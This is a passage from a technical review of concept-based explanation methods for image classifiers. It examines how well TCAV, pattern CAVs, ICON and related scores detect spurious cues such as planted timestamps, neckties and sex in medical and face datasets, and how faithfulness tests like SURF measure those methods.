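The network is the same in both rows, and adding the lens raises its logit by the same amount. So at a correlation of 0.94, a score of 2% doesn't show that the network hardly uses the lens. If the lens had a weight of 0.6 and the lesion 0.4, the lens would get 98%. The researchers measured how ICON responds to shortcut strength only on an audit set with a correlation of 0.30, where the rule distorts the scores much less. An analyst who wants to find weak shortcuts should first reduce the correlation in the audit set.

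The label's share can also include credit that belongs to several shortcuts at once. Suppose a network adds up three shortcuts, each of which matches a two-class label in 80% of the examples, with independent errors. The sum correlates more strongly with the label than with any one shortcut. The method therefore scores the label first and assigns it 63%, which leaves 12% for each shortcut. The researchers treat the label's share as a stand-in for proper features that nobody has annotated, but this network uses no such features.

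ICON's developers chose the rule to reduce false positives, and they recommend confirming its findings with targeted tests. They also designed the simulation and the planted artifacts used to evaluate it. Three of them had helped develop the pattern CAV, so they probably didn't put that competing method at a disadvantage through unfamiliarity. Still, the tests focus on the errors that ICON avoids and provide much less evidence about the cues it might miss.

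### Planted timestamps and brightness

Pahde and colleagues planted artifacts in images to test whether CAVs point in the right direction. They added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019, and they brightened 20% of the images in one of the five age groups in a set of hand X-rays. Because they could add either artifact to any image, they could measure how the activations differed between the same image with and without it. They took that difference as the true concept direction and compared the CAVs with it.

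The pattern CAV was closer to the true direction in every convolutional layer of a VGG16, although a support vector machine detected the artifact better. An analyst who chooses the CAV with the highest classification accuracy may therefore choose one that points further from the concept. The feature maps with the largest weights in the pattern CAV responded to the timestamp, while some of those in the classifier's CAV responded to unrelated features.

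Planting the artifacts at random favoured the pattern CAV, because the difference between average activations with and without a randomly planted artifact estimates the average change in activations within the counterfactual pairs.

A further experiment tested the directions by using them to change the network. The researchers continued training with an additional penalty equal to the squared concept sensitivity,

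penalty = (∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*)²

which discourages the network from responding along the CAV. They then measured accuracy on clean test pictures and on the same pictures with the artifact added to all of them. The second measurement includes many conflicts, since most of the pictures with a timestamp do not show melanoma. For the VGG16 trained with timestamps, the results were:

| CAV used in the correction | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, all with timestamps | TCAV score's distance from 0.5 |
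| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82% | 28% | 0.14 |
| Logistic regression | 82% | 37% | 0.07 |
| Support vector machine | 81% | 36% | 0.10 |
| Pattern | 80% | 69% | 0.10 |

Penalising the pattern CAV removed most of the network's reliance on timestamps, whereas penalising the classifiers' CAVs removed little. This result is better evidence for the pattern CAV than its angle to the true direction, because it comes from the network's behaviour. But the advantage varied between networks. In a ResNet-18, the pattern CAV was best for timestamps, but clean accuracy fell from 84% to 76%. For brightness, logistic regression did better, with 74% accuracy on the brightened pictures against 67% for the pattern CAV.

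The last column of the table shows that the TCAV score, the share of positive sensitivities, was a poor guide to how far the artifact could mislead a network. The researchers computed these scores with the true direction for each picture, so a badly estimated CAV cannot explain the mismatch. Two of the corrected networks had the same distance of 0.10, but timestamps reduced the accuracy of one to 36% and left the other at 69%. The accuracy of the network with the smallest distance still fell to 37%. Before any correction, brightness lowered the X-ray network's accuracy by 28 percentage points, and its distance was 0.29. Timestamps lowered the skin network's accuracy by 54 points, but its distance was only 0.14.

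The experiment also shows why removing the microscope lens was an incomplete test of reliance. A network trained with timestamps on only 1% of melanoma pictures failed when every picture had one. A network trained with the lens in 10% of melanoma pictures lost only 0.2 points when the lens was removed, but it might still have called many harmless moles melanoma if the lens had appeared in their pictures. ICON's rising scores match the removal results, but those results don't show whether the scores would also match the outcome of a conflict test.

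### Layers, neighbours and position

A planted cue can mislead a concept score even when the analyst chooses the examples carefully. *Explaining Explainability* introduces a dataset, Elements, to study three ways this happens. Each picture contains several small objects, and the researchers control every object's colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position. They define classes by combinations of these properties, such as "striped triangles", so a network can classify accurately only if it detects the combination.

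The first problem is that scores from different layers can disagree. Let *g* be the part of the network between two layers. A CAV *v*₁ in the earlier layer and a CAV *v*₂ in the later one have the same effect on every picture only if

*g*(*a* + *v*₁) = *g*(*a*) + *v*₂

for all activations *a*. The usual step between layers breaks this rule. It replaces negative numbers with zero, so moving an activation from 2 to 3 raises the result by 1, while moving it from −3 to −2 changes nothing. No single *v*₂ can match both. The paper proves that the equation holds only if *g* is linear, apart from a possible component that repeats exactly with every step of *v*₁, which is unlikely in a trained network. In a ResNet-50, even a *v*₂ optimised to match *v*₁ left an error.

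In Elements, the score for "cross" in the class "solid red squares" was positive in one layer and negative in the next, although classifiers recognised shapes with more than 93% accuracy in both. A cross is no evidence for a red square, so at least the positive score was misleading. To measure how common such disagreements are, the researchers took all the significant scores for a concept and class and computed

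consistency = |2 × (share of layers that score above random CAVs) − 1|

The consistency score is 1 if all the layers agree on the sign and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 in Elements and 0.87 for a selection of classes and concepts in an ImageNet network. Even splits were rare (5.5% and 2.1% of cases), but the score was 0.5 or lower in 23% and 14% of cases. In those cases, at least a quarter of the layers had the opposite sign from the rest, which an analyst who tested only one layer would not have noticed.

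The second problem is correlated concepts. The researchers trained one network on data in which every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common, and another on data in which only triangles could be red. In the second network, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" pointed in more similar directions, and "red" received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on stripes and shape. The network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so the researchers thought the network was unlikely to have used colour.

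This accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because every red object in the second dataset is a triangle. A network could count red as evidence for a triangle without ever making a mistake, and recognise the other triangles by their shape. The high score for "red" may therefore be correct or a false positive. Testing the network on a red striped square would help to show which.

Each object in Elements has one colour, and the CAV for "red" often pointed away from those for "blue" and "green", much as the tag CAVs in the caption experiment pointed away from the other tags. The score for "red" therefore measures the effect of making a picture less blue and less green as well as more red.

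The third problem is that a CAV can depend on where the concept appears in the picture. A convolutional layer has separate activations for each region of the picture, so a CAV has separate weights for each region. The researchers mapped the length of the CAV's weight vector in each region. When they trained a CAV for "red" on pictures with red objects only on the left, the weights were large on the left and almost zero on the right. The score then hardly depends on how the network responds to red objects on the right. Similarly, a CAV for printed captions could end up representing only captions at the bottom of the picture.

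One experiment used a class defined as "striped triangles on the left" and separate concept activation vectors (CAVs) for each side of the image. Stripes and triangles on the left had high scores, while the scores for those on the right often did not differ significantly from random. The scores correctly reflected that the class depended on position.

*Explaining Explainability* recommends one check for each problem: computing scores in several layers, comparing the directions of related concepts to see whether the similarities make sense, and mapping the weights by position. These checks can expose a bad CAV, but one that passes may still include an unlabelled cue that correlates with the concept in every layer.

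### Choosing the example pictures

The same researchers applied their checks to a melanoma classifier and found that the pictures without the concept mattered as much as those with it. They used 12 clinical concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels. When they contrasted each concept with random skin pictures, the concept classifiers reached only 50% to 65% accuracy. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when they instead used pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the concept.

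Many of the new TCAV scores were consistent across layers, and irregular features scored high for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect. But the CAV for regular blood vessels was more similar to the one for irregular blood vessels than to any other, although the two concepts are opposites. The researchers suspect that this happened because both CAVs had the same comparison pictures, which showed no vessels. If so, each CAV pointed partly towards blood vessels in general. They concluded that they could not interpret either set of scores, even though many of the scores had passed the significance test and agreed with medical knowledge.

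Bias in the concept pictures also affected the results. For dark borders, the CAV's weights were concentrated at the top of the picture. Training on randomly flipped copies raised the CAV's accuracy and made its score significant in more layers. For rulers, the score was positive in one layer and negative in a later one. The two CAVs were almost equally accurate, so there was no good reason to believe either score.

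According to *ICON decomposition*, Ramaswamy and colleagues' *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (2023) found that small changes to a concept's examples, or a different choice of audit set, can shift importance scores substantially. Deliberately altering the example images can also change a score.

Collecting good examples is laborious, so analysts increasingly generate them. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) compared real and generated pictures for 41 concepts, including textures (such as "cracked"), materials and objects. They collected 3,860 real pictures and made 200 per concept with each of three image generators. They computed CAVs in four image networks and scored the concepts with TCAV and Visual-TCAV.

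Astolfi and colleagues' most direct comparison is the angle between the CAV from real pictures and the CAV from generated ones. This angle is hard to interpret alone, because two sets of real pictures also give different CAVs. So they also split the pictures of each kind into two random halves and measured how similar the resulting CAVs were as the halves grew. If the CAVs from two halves of the real pictures are much more similar to each other than to those from generated pictures, sampling error cannot explain the difference.

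They conclude that generating examples from a fixed prompt still poses challenges and leaves questions open. One possible source of trouble is the wording of the prompts. The texture prompt specifies a realistic close-up in natural lighting and encourages "rich, colorful surfaces". If the comparison pictures are ordinary photographs, close-ups and strong colours will be more common among the concept pictures, and the CAV for "striped" will point partly towards those features. A network that responds to strong colours could then give "striped" a high score without relying on stripes.

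Astolfi and colleagues also used one of the generators to remove concepts from photographs, such as the grass around a golf ball, and recomputed the scores. They reasoned that a generated concept is a good substitute if its score changes as much as the real concept's does. This test doesn't always work with TCAV. In a layer followed only by averaging and a linear step, the gradient of the logit is the same for every picture, so removing the grass doesn't change the TCAV score. The real and generated concepts would then both show a change of zero and appear to match, even if their CAVs pointed in different directions. Visual-TCAV doesn't have this limitation, since its score depends on the activations in each picture.

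## Concept scores on networks whose cues are unknown

People mostly want concept scores for networks in which nobody planted a shortcut, so they have no known answer to compare the scores with. They can still compare the scores with their expectations or with the network's mistakes, score concepts that ought to be irrelevant, and run follow-up experiments, but these checks differ greatly in strength.

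### Stripes, arms and aprons

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two networks trained on ImageNet. Many scores matched common sense: "red" mattered for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. With only 30 example pictures per concept, "arms" scored higher for dumbbells than the other concepts they tried. Other scores suggested bias. "Female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and one racial group was highly relevant to "ping-pong ball".

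A concept score that agrees with common sense is weak evidence that a network relies on the concept. The zebra test compared stripes with dots and zigzags, so a random ranking would put stripes first one time in three. Stripes came first in every layer that passed the significance test, but layers of the same network are not independent trials.

A high score is also weak evidence if concepts that the network ignores often get one too. Suppose "striped" scores high in 95% of networks that rely on stripes to recognize zebras and in 60% of those that don't. If we were already 90% sure that a network relied on stripes, a high score would raise this only to 93%. For a more surprising concept, such as "female" for aprons, we might start at 30%, and a high score would raise this to 40% at the same rates. The real rates are unknown, but if they are like these, a high TCAV score would barely change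 what we already believed about zebras, and the finding about aprons would still be more likely wrong than right.

The dumbbell result has some independent support. Earlier researchers had searched for an image that strongly activated a neuron for dumbbells, and the image they found included an arm holding one. Such a search changes the pixels and follows the network's response, so it is more direct evidence of reliance than common sense is. However, the search usually starts from a random image, so its result may be weak evidence about ordinary photographs. Comparing the network's logits for dumbbells in a hand and on a rack would be a better test. One could similarly photograph the same apron on a man and on a woman.

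Kim and colleagues also noticed that the race concept's signal for ping-pong balls grew stronger towards the output, where they take scores to represent a more direct influence on the prediction. Pfau and colleagues' class scores also moved further from neutral in later layers, but they attribute this to the rest of the network becoming closer to linear, so a stronger signal does not necessarily mean a larger effect.

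### An error in grading eye disease

Comparing scores with a network's mistakes is more informative, because the mistakes are part of its behaviour. Kim and colleagues did this with a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness, from level 0 (none) to level 4. At level 4, the concepts doctors use for the diagnosis had high TCAV scores, and an irrelevant concept had a low one. At level 1, aneurysms had a relatively high score, although doctors associate them with a higher level. The network also often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the network to give aneurysms less weight at level 1.

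The score explains this error less well than it seems to. By TCAV's definition, a high score for level 1 means that moving towards "aneurysms" raises the level 1 logit, which on its own would make the network answer "level 1" more often. The aneurysms could explain the error only if they raised the level 2 logit even more, and the score for level 1 doesn't measure that.

Scores for both levels would not settle this because, as with the "cat" captions, TCAV does not show which logit rises more. If aneurysms raised the level 1 logit more, giving them less weight would make the error more common. One could first check whether the network misgrades level 1 eyes more often when they contain aneurysms, and then edit the aneurysms out of some images.

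### Sharks, aprons and negative controls

Another way to test concept scores is to look for significant scores where there should be none. Pfau and colleagues paired two ImageNet classes with concepts that seemed unrelated to them, textures for the great white shark and colours for the apron. They tested five layers of GoogLeNet, evenly spaced from early to late, and counted every significant result as a false positive.

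With TCAV's t-test, every result was significant for both classes, even after correction for multiple tests. Pfau and colleagues then varied the score and the significance test separately. The table gives the share of significant results for textures and the shark, before correction.

| Significance test | TCAV's sensitivities | Robust CAV's steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| t-test | 100% | 93% |
| Comparison with random directions | 80% | 40% |
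| Permutation test | 60% | 13% |

Replacing TCAV's t-test with a permutation test, which compares the score with scores from shuffled labels, cut its rate from 100% to 60%. Replacing only the score with Robust CAV's hardly helped, but replacing both the score and the test lowered the rate to 13%. For colours and the apron, Robust CAV with the permutation test had a rate of 5%. Correcting for multiple tests reduced both the 13% and the 5% to zero.

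These percentages probably come from few tests. Three textures in five layers would make 15 tests, so 60% would be nine of them and 13% would be two. The zeros after correction also reflect a strict threshold. If Pfau and colleagues corrected for 15 tests, a concept passed only if at most one of the 500 shuffled scores was as extreme as the real one, so a real but modest effect could easily fail.

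A 60% pass rate is compatible with a valid permutation test because texture labels carry information. The pass rate of about 5% expected at the 0.05 level applies only to labels that carry none. A CAV trained on texture labels separates one texture from the others, but it can also pick up other differences between the pictures, such as brightness or the amount of fine detail. If the shark logit depends on fine detail, the concept can pass even if the network doesn't rely on the texture itself. The test therefore rules out a CAV from meaningless labels but not one that includes the wrong cue.

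The network may also rely on these concepts. Pfau and colleagues picked the pairs by intuition and acknowledge that they did not know the network's true sensitivity. Ripples around a shark could resemble a zigzag, and aprons may be white more often than other clothes. Intuition is especially doubtful for aprons, since Kim and colleagues found "female" relevant to them, and few people would have listed that as a property of an apron. Nobody recoloured the aprons and recorded the logits, so we can't say how many of the significant results were false positives.

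Pfau and colleagues mention untrained networks as an alternative control, on the grounds that the right answer is then known. They worry that CAVs are often less accurate in untrained networks, so a low rate of false positives might not carry over to trained ones. A further problem is that an untrained network's output depends on colour, because its random weights turn a change of colour into an arbitrary change in the logits. A score that detects this dependence is not wrong.

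The t-test result undermines the t-test even if the controls were badly chosen. Every concept also passed when Pfau and colleagues repeated two of TCAV's original experiments, and a test that every concept passes provides no evidence about any particular one. In the original study the t-test did reject some CAVs, including "dotted" for zebras in one layer, so the problem may depend on how the analyst sets up the test. In the repetition, the permutation test accepted some layers and rejected others, but without a known answer Pfau and colleagues could not tell whether GoogLeNet uses zigzags to recognise zebras.

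### Sex and binge drinking

A concept score can also suggest an experiment that could prove the score wrong. *ICON decomposition* describes two such cases with brain scans from UK Biobank, a large health study of middle-aged and older people in Britain. In both, the researchers compared ICON, which divides a layer's variance among all the concepts at once, with linear probes, which score each concept separately. They used 30 concepts, including health, income and scanner settings, plus the label the network predicts.

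The first network predicted binge drinking from brain scans. An earlier study had found that this was possible in adolescents, and the researchers wanted to know whether it was also possible in older people. They trained a three-dimensional ResNet-18 to distinguish people who binged at least weekly from people who never did. Its accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

ICON attributed the largest share of the logit's variance to sex, and that share grew steadily from the first layer to the last. Once sex was accounted for, the binge-drinking label explained almost no additional variance. The probe also ranked sex highly, but it gave weight to the label, body mass index and past addiction too. The probe's results therefore left it unclear whether the network had detected a sign of binge drinking or only distinguished men from women.

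The researchers retrained the network on a sample of similar size in which sex was unrelated to drinking. Accuracy fell to 53.3%, so the network lost about two thirds of its original advantage over guessing. With around 1,200 people in each test set, the standard deviation of accuracy due to chance is about 1.4 percentage points. The drop is too large to attribute to chance, and the remaining 3.3 points above guessing may be a faint real signal.

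A simple calculation also supports the shortcut. The correlation between sex and binge drinking in the first sample was 0.23. If both classes and both sexes were equally common, a classifier that knew only a person's sex would be right

(1 + 0.23) / 2 = 61.5%

of the time. The network's 60.0% therefore requires no information about drinking beyond sex.

But the 53.3% comes from a new, retrained network. It measures how well a network can do without the correlation, which doesn't quite show what the first network relied on. A more direct test would measure the first network's accuracy separately for men and women. If it used only sex, it would give nearly everyone of the same sex the same answer, so within a group of men or women with equal numbers of bingers and non-bingers, it would do no better than guessing. Neither test separates sex from brain features that differ between men and women,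 which are what the network must detect in a scan.

The retraining also does little to decide between ICON and the probe on sex, since both ranked it highly. It mainly supports ICON over the probe on whether the network had learned much about binge drinking beyond sex. A second architecture trained on the first sample again gave sex the largest share, which suggests that the shortcut comes from the data rather than from the ResNet.

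### Eight concepts and a brain-age network

The second network predicted a person's age from a brain scan, with an average error of 2.89 years. Researchers hope the gap between predicted and actual age measures accelerated ageing caused by disease. The gap would be less useful if the network relied on scanner settings or social characteristics that correlate with age.

ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the prediction to age and left about 22% unexplained. All the other concepts it identified together accounted for less than 1%. The probe instead gave high scores to employment status, sex, reaction time, household income and blood pressure. The researchers selected the five highest-ranked concepts from each method for testing, excluding age. Reaction time and blood pressure were on both lists, so there were eight concepts in total.

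The first test checked whether the network used a concept as a proxy for age. The researchers drew two groups with the same age distribution from people held out of training. The concept kept its usual correlation with age in the first group, and they selected the second group to nearly remove that correlation. A network that relied on the correlation should make larger errors in the second group. For the six concepts they could test, the average error changed by at most 0.069 years, or about 25 days, and none of the changes was significant.

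The second test checked whether the network's prediction depended on each concept after accounting for age and the other seven concepts. The researchers predicted both the network's output and the concept from these other variables, then checked whether the two sets of errors were correlated. The dependence was significant for scan date, reaction time and frequency of alcohol use, which were ICON's top three concepts after age. Three concepts chosen at random from the eight would match these one time in 56.

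Neither test supported employment status, income or sex, the three concepts that only the probe ranked highly. This is good evidence against large effects but weaker evidence against small ones. The first test also found nothing for ICON's concepts, so it gives no reason to prefer either method. It is also insensitive, because if the network's errors are roughly normal, randomly shifting each prediction up or down by half a year would increase the average error by only about 0.03 years.

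The first test was also impossible for employment status, the probe's highest-ranked concept after age, because the youngest groups contained no retired people. The same problem ruled out the test for ICON's top concept, the date of the scan. Under the second test's strict criterion, a concept counted only if its largest *p*-value across five versions of the network was below 0.00625. Blood pressure, which both methods had ranked in their top five, narrowly failed at 0.0065, and income failed at 0.011.

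A concept can be significant in the second test without being a shortcut. Heavy drinking might age the brain, and a network that correctly recognised the signs of ageing would then predict a higher age for heavy drinkers than for others of the same age. Its output would depend on alcohol use even after accounting for age, which is what researchers want from a measure of accelerated ageing. Dependence on the scan date is more worrying because the date has no such biological role, although participants scanned at different times may also have differed in health.

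### Neckties and hair colour

Some researchers have tried to infer the correct score from the training data. In *E-TCAV*, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of convolutional network to tell blond hair from other hair in CelebA's celebrity portraits. They reasoned that a network might learn neckties as a shortcut, since 99.35% of the blond people wear no necktie. If so, "necktie" should have a high TCAV score for "not blond" and a low one for "blond".

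With pattern CAVs, Aslam and colleagues found a score of 1.000 for "not blond" in every layer they reported. With CAVs from a support vector machine, most scores were also high, but three were close to 0.5 and not significant. They concluded that both methods had found the right direction and that pattern CAVs could be trusted equally.

This argument assumes what it needs to show. The correlation between neckties and hair colour can produce the expected score even in a network that looks only at hair. For example, suppose 15% of the people are blond and 7% wear a necktie. About 98.6% of the people with neckties are then not blond, compared with 84.0% of the rest. If non-blond hair adds 10 to the "not blond" logit and neckties add nothing, the formula for a difference-of-means CAV in a linear network gives

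concept sensitivity = 0 + (0.986 − 0.840) × 10 ≈ 1.5

"Necktie" gets a TCAV score of 1, as Aslam and colleagues expected. They took their examples from CelebA and chose them only by whether the person wore a necktie, so the match doesn't show whether the CAV is correct or also includes hair colour. If the networks ignore neckties, the scores near 0.5 were more accurate.

The correlation also gives little reason to expect a shortcut. With the same proportions, about 92% of people who are not blond also wear no necktie, so the absence of a necktie is weak evidence of hair colour. A classifier given only the presence or absence of a necktie would answer "not blond" for everyone, as it would without that information. Hair colour is directly visible, and in experiments by Goyal and colleagues, networks tended to ignore a correlated object when the main task was easy. Aslam and colleagues report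 no test of how adding or removing a necktie changes the output.

They also compared scores between layers, another check that needs no known answer. For each earlier layer, they computed its agreement with the last layer before the logits:

agreement = average over concepts of (1 − |earlier score − last-layer score|)

With pattern CAVs, agreement was mostly above 0.75 in the four layers before the last one. Aslam and colleagues therefore propose using the last layer's scores, which are quick to compute, instead of the other layers' scores. But the last layer's scores are usually 0 or 1, so an earlier layer that always scored 0.5 would still have an agreement of 0.5. Agreement was also sometimes much lower. In one network trained on CelebA, it was 0.200 for the closest of the earlier layers.

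High agreement doesn't show that the scores are correct. If people wearing neckties in the audit set tend to have dark hair, the necktie CAV can tilt towards dark hair in every layer that encodes hair colour. On CelebA, agreement was 1.000 in all five earlier layers of both the ResNet-50 and the Inception network, but we would also expect this if every layer had the same bias.

### Reproducing the output

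If the concepts and their scores really explain a network, one should be able to calculate its output from them. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, a paper from the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR, turn this idea into a test. They apply it to methods that find their own concept directions instead of asking an analyst for examples. Each method returns a list of directions and an importance for each one. The test uses them to estimate every class's logit:

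estimated logit = sum over concepts of (importance for the class × strength of the concept in the picture)

Kumar and Ahuja then measure two errors. The first is the average difference between the estimated and actual logits. For the second, they convert both sets of logits to probabilities and take half the sum of the absolute differences, which gives a value from 0 to 1. They call the test Surrogate Faithfulness, or SURF.

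They first checked the test on explanations of known quality. The best possible explanation uses the network's own last-layer weights, which reproduce the logits except for a constant. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the directions as well. One older test gave the explanation with random importances a perfect result, because it doesn't use the importances. In another older test, the best explanation matched the network's top class for 9% of pictures, while the one with random directions and importances matched it for 98%. That test trains a small network to fill in the missing steps, so it can partly measure what the small network has learned.

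The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 that classifies pictures of objects. Each of the seven existing methods could use five concepts per class.

| Explanation | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The network's own weights | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Own directions, random importances | 2.70 | 0.862 | 97.5% |
| Random directions and importances | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |
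| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful to the network. Several nearly always identify the network's top class but get the other probabilities badly wrong. One reason is that most methods find each class's concepts using only pictures of that class, so their estimates can be wrong on pictures of anything else. Adding more concepts steadily improved only MCD and HU-MCD, while some other methods improved little or got worse.

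The test does not apply directly to TCAV, whose score is the share of inputs with positive sensitivity to a concept, because these scores cannot be added up into a logit. An analyst could use average sensitivities instead, but the explanation would still fail if the list of concepts was incomplete. A network might rely on captions as much as a score indicates and also rely on other cues that the analyst did not test. The test also covers only the last layer, after which the network is linear.

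Passing it would not prove that a named concept is the cue, because the calculation doesn't use names. The perfect explanation is one unnamed direction per class. In the small network whose cab logit is 2*a*₁, where *a*₁ responds to cabs and *a*₂ to captions, the direction (1, 0) with an importance of 2 reproduces the logit exactly. If the pictures that most strongly activate this direction all show captioned cabs, an analyst might name it "caption", and the error would still be zero.

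Even a wrong direction can go unnoticed if the test pictures contain the same correlation as the training data. Suppose every test picture has both a cab and a caption, or neither. An explanation that uses the caption direction and estimates the logit as 2*a*₂ is then off by about 0.45 on average, only because of noise. On a captioned picture without a cab, it is off by about 2. The definition of faithfulness that Kumar and Ahuja start from requires the explanation to work for every possible input, but any actual test uses a finite set of pictures. That set has to include pictures with only one of the two cues to reveal this error.

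Kumar and Ahuja reject the more common approach of deleting important concepts and measuring how much the output changes. They argue that setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, may alter other concepts, and may produce activations unlike any the network normally has. Removal tests on pictures have the same problems. But deletion tests do measure how the network responds to a change, whereas the SURF test only checks whether a formula matches outputs the network has already produced. An explanation that passes SURF still needs to be tested by changing the named concept in the picture.
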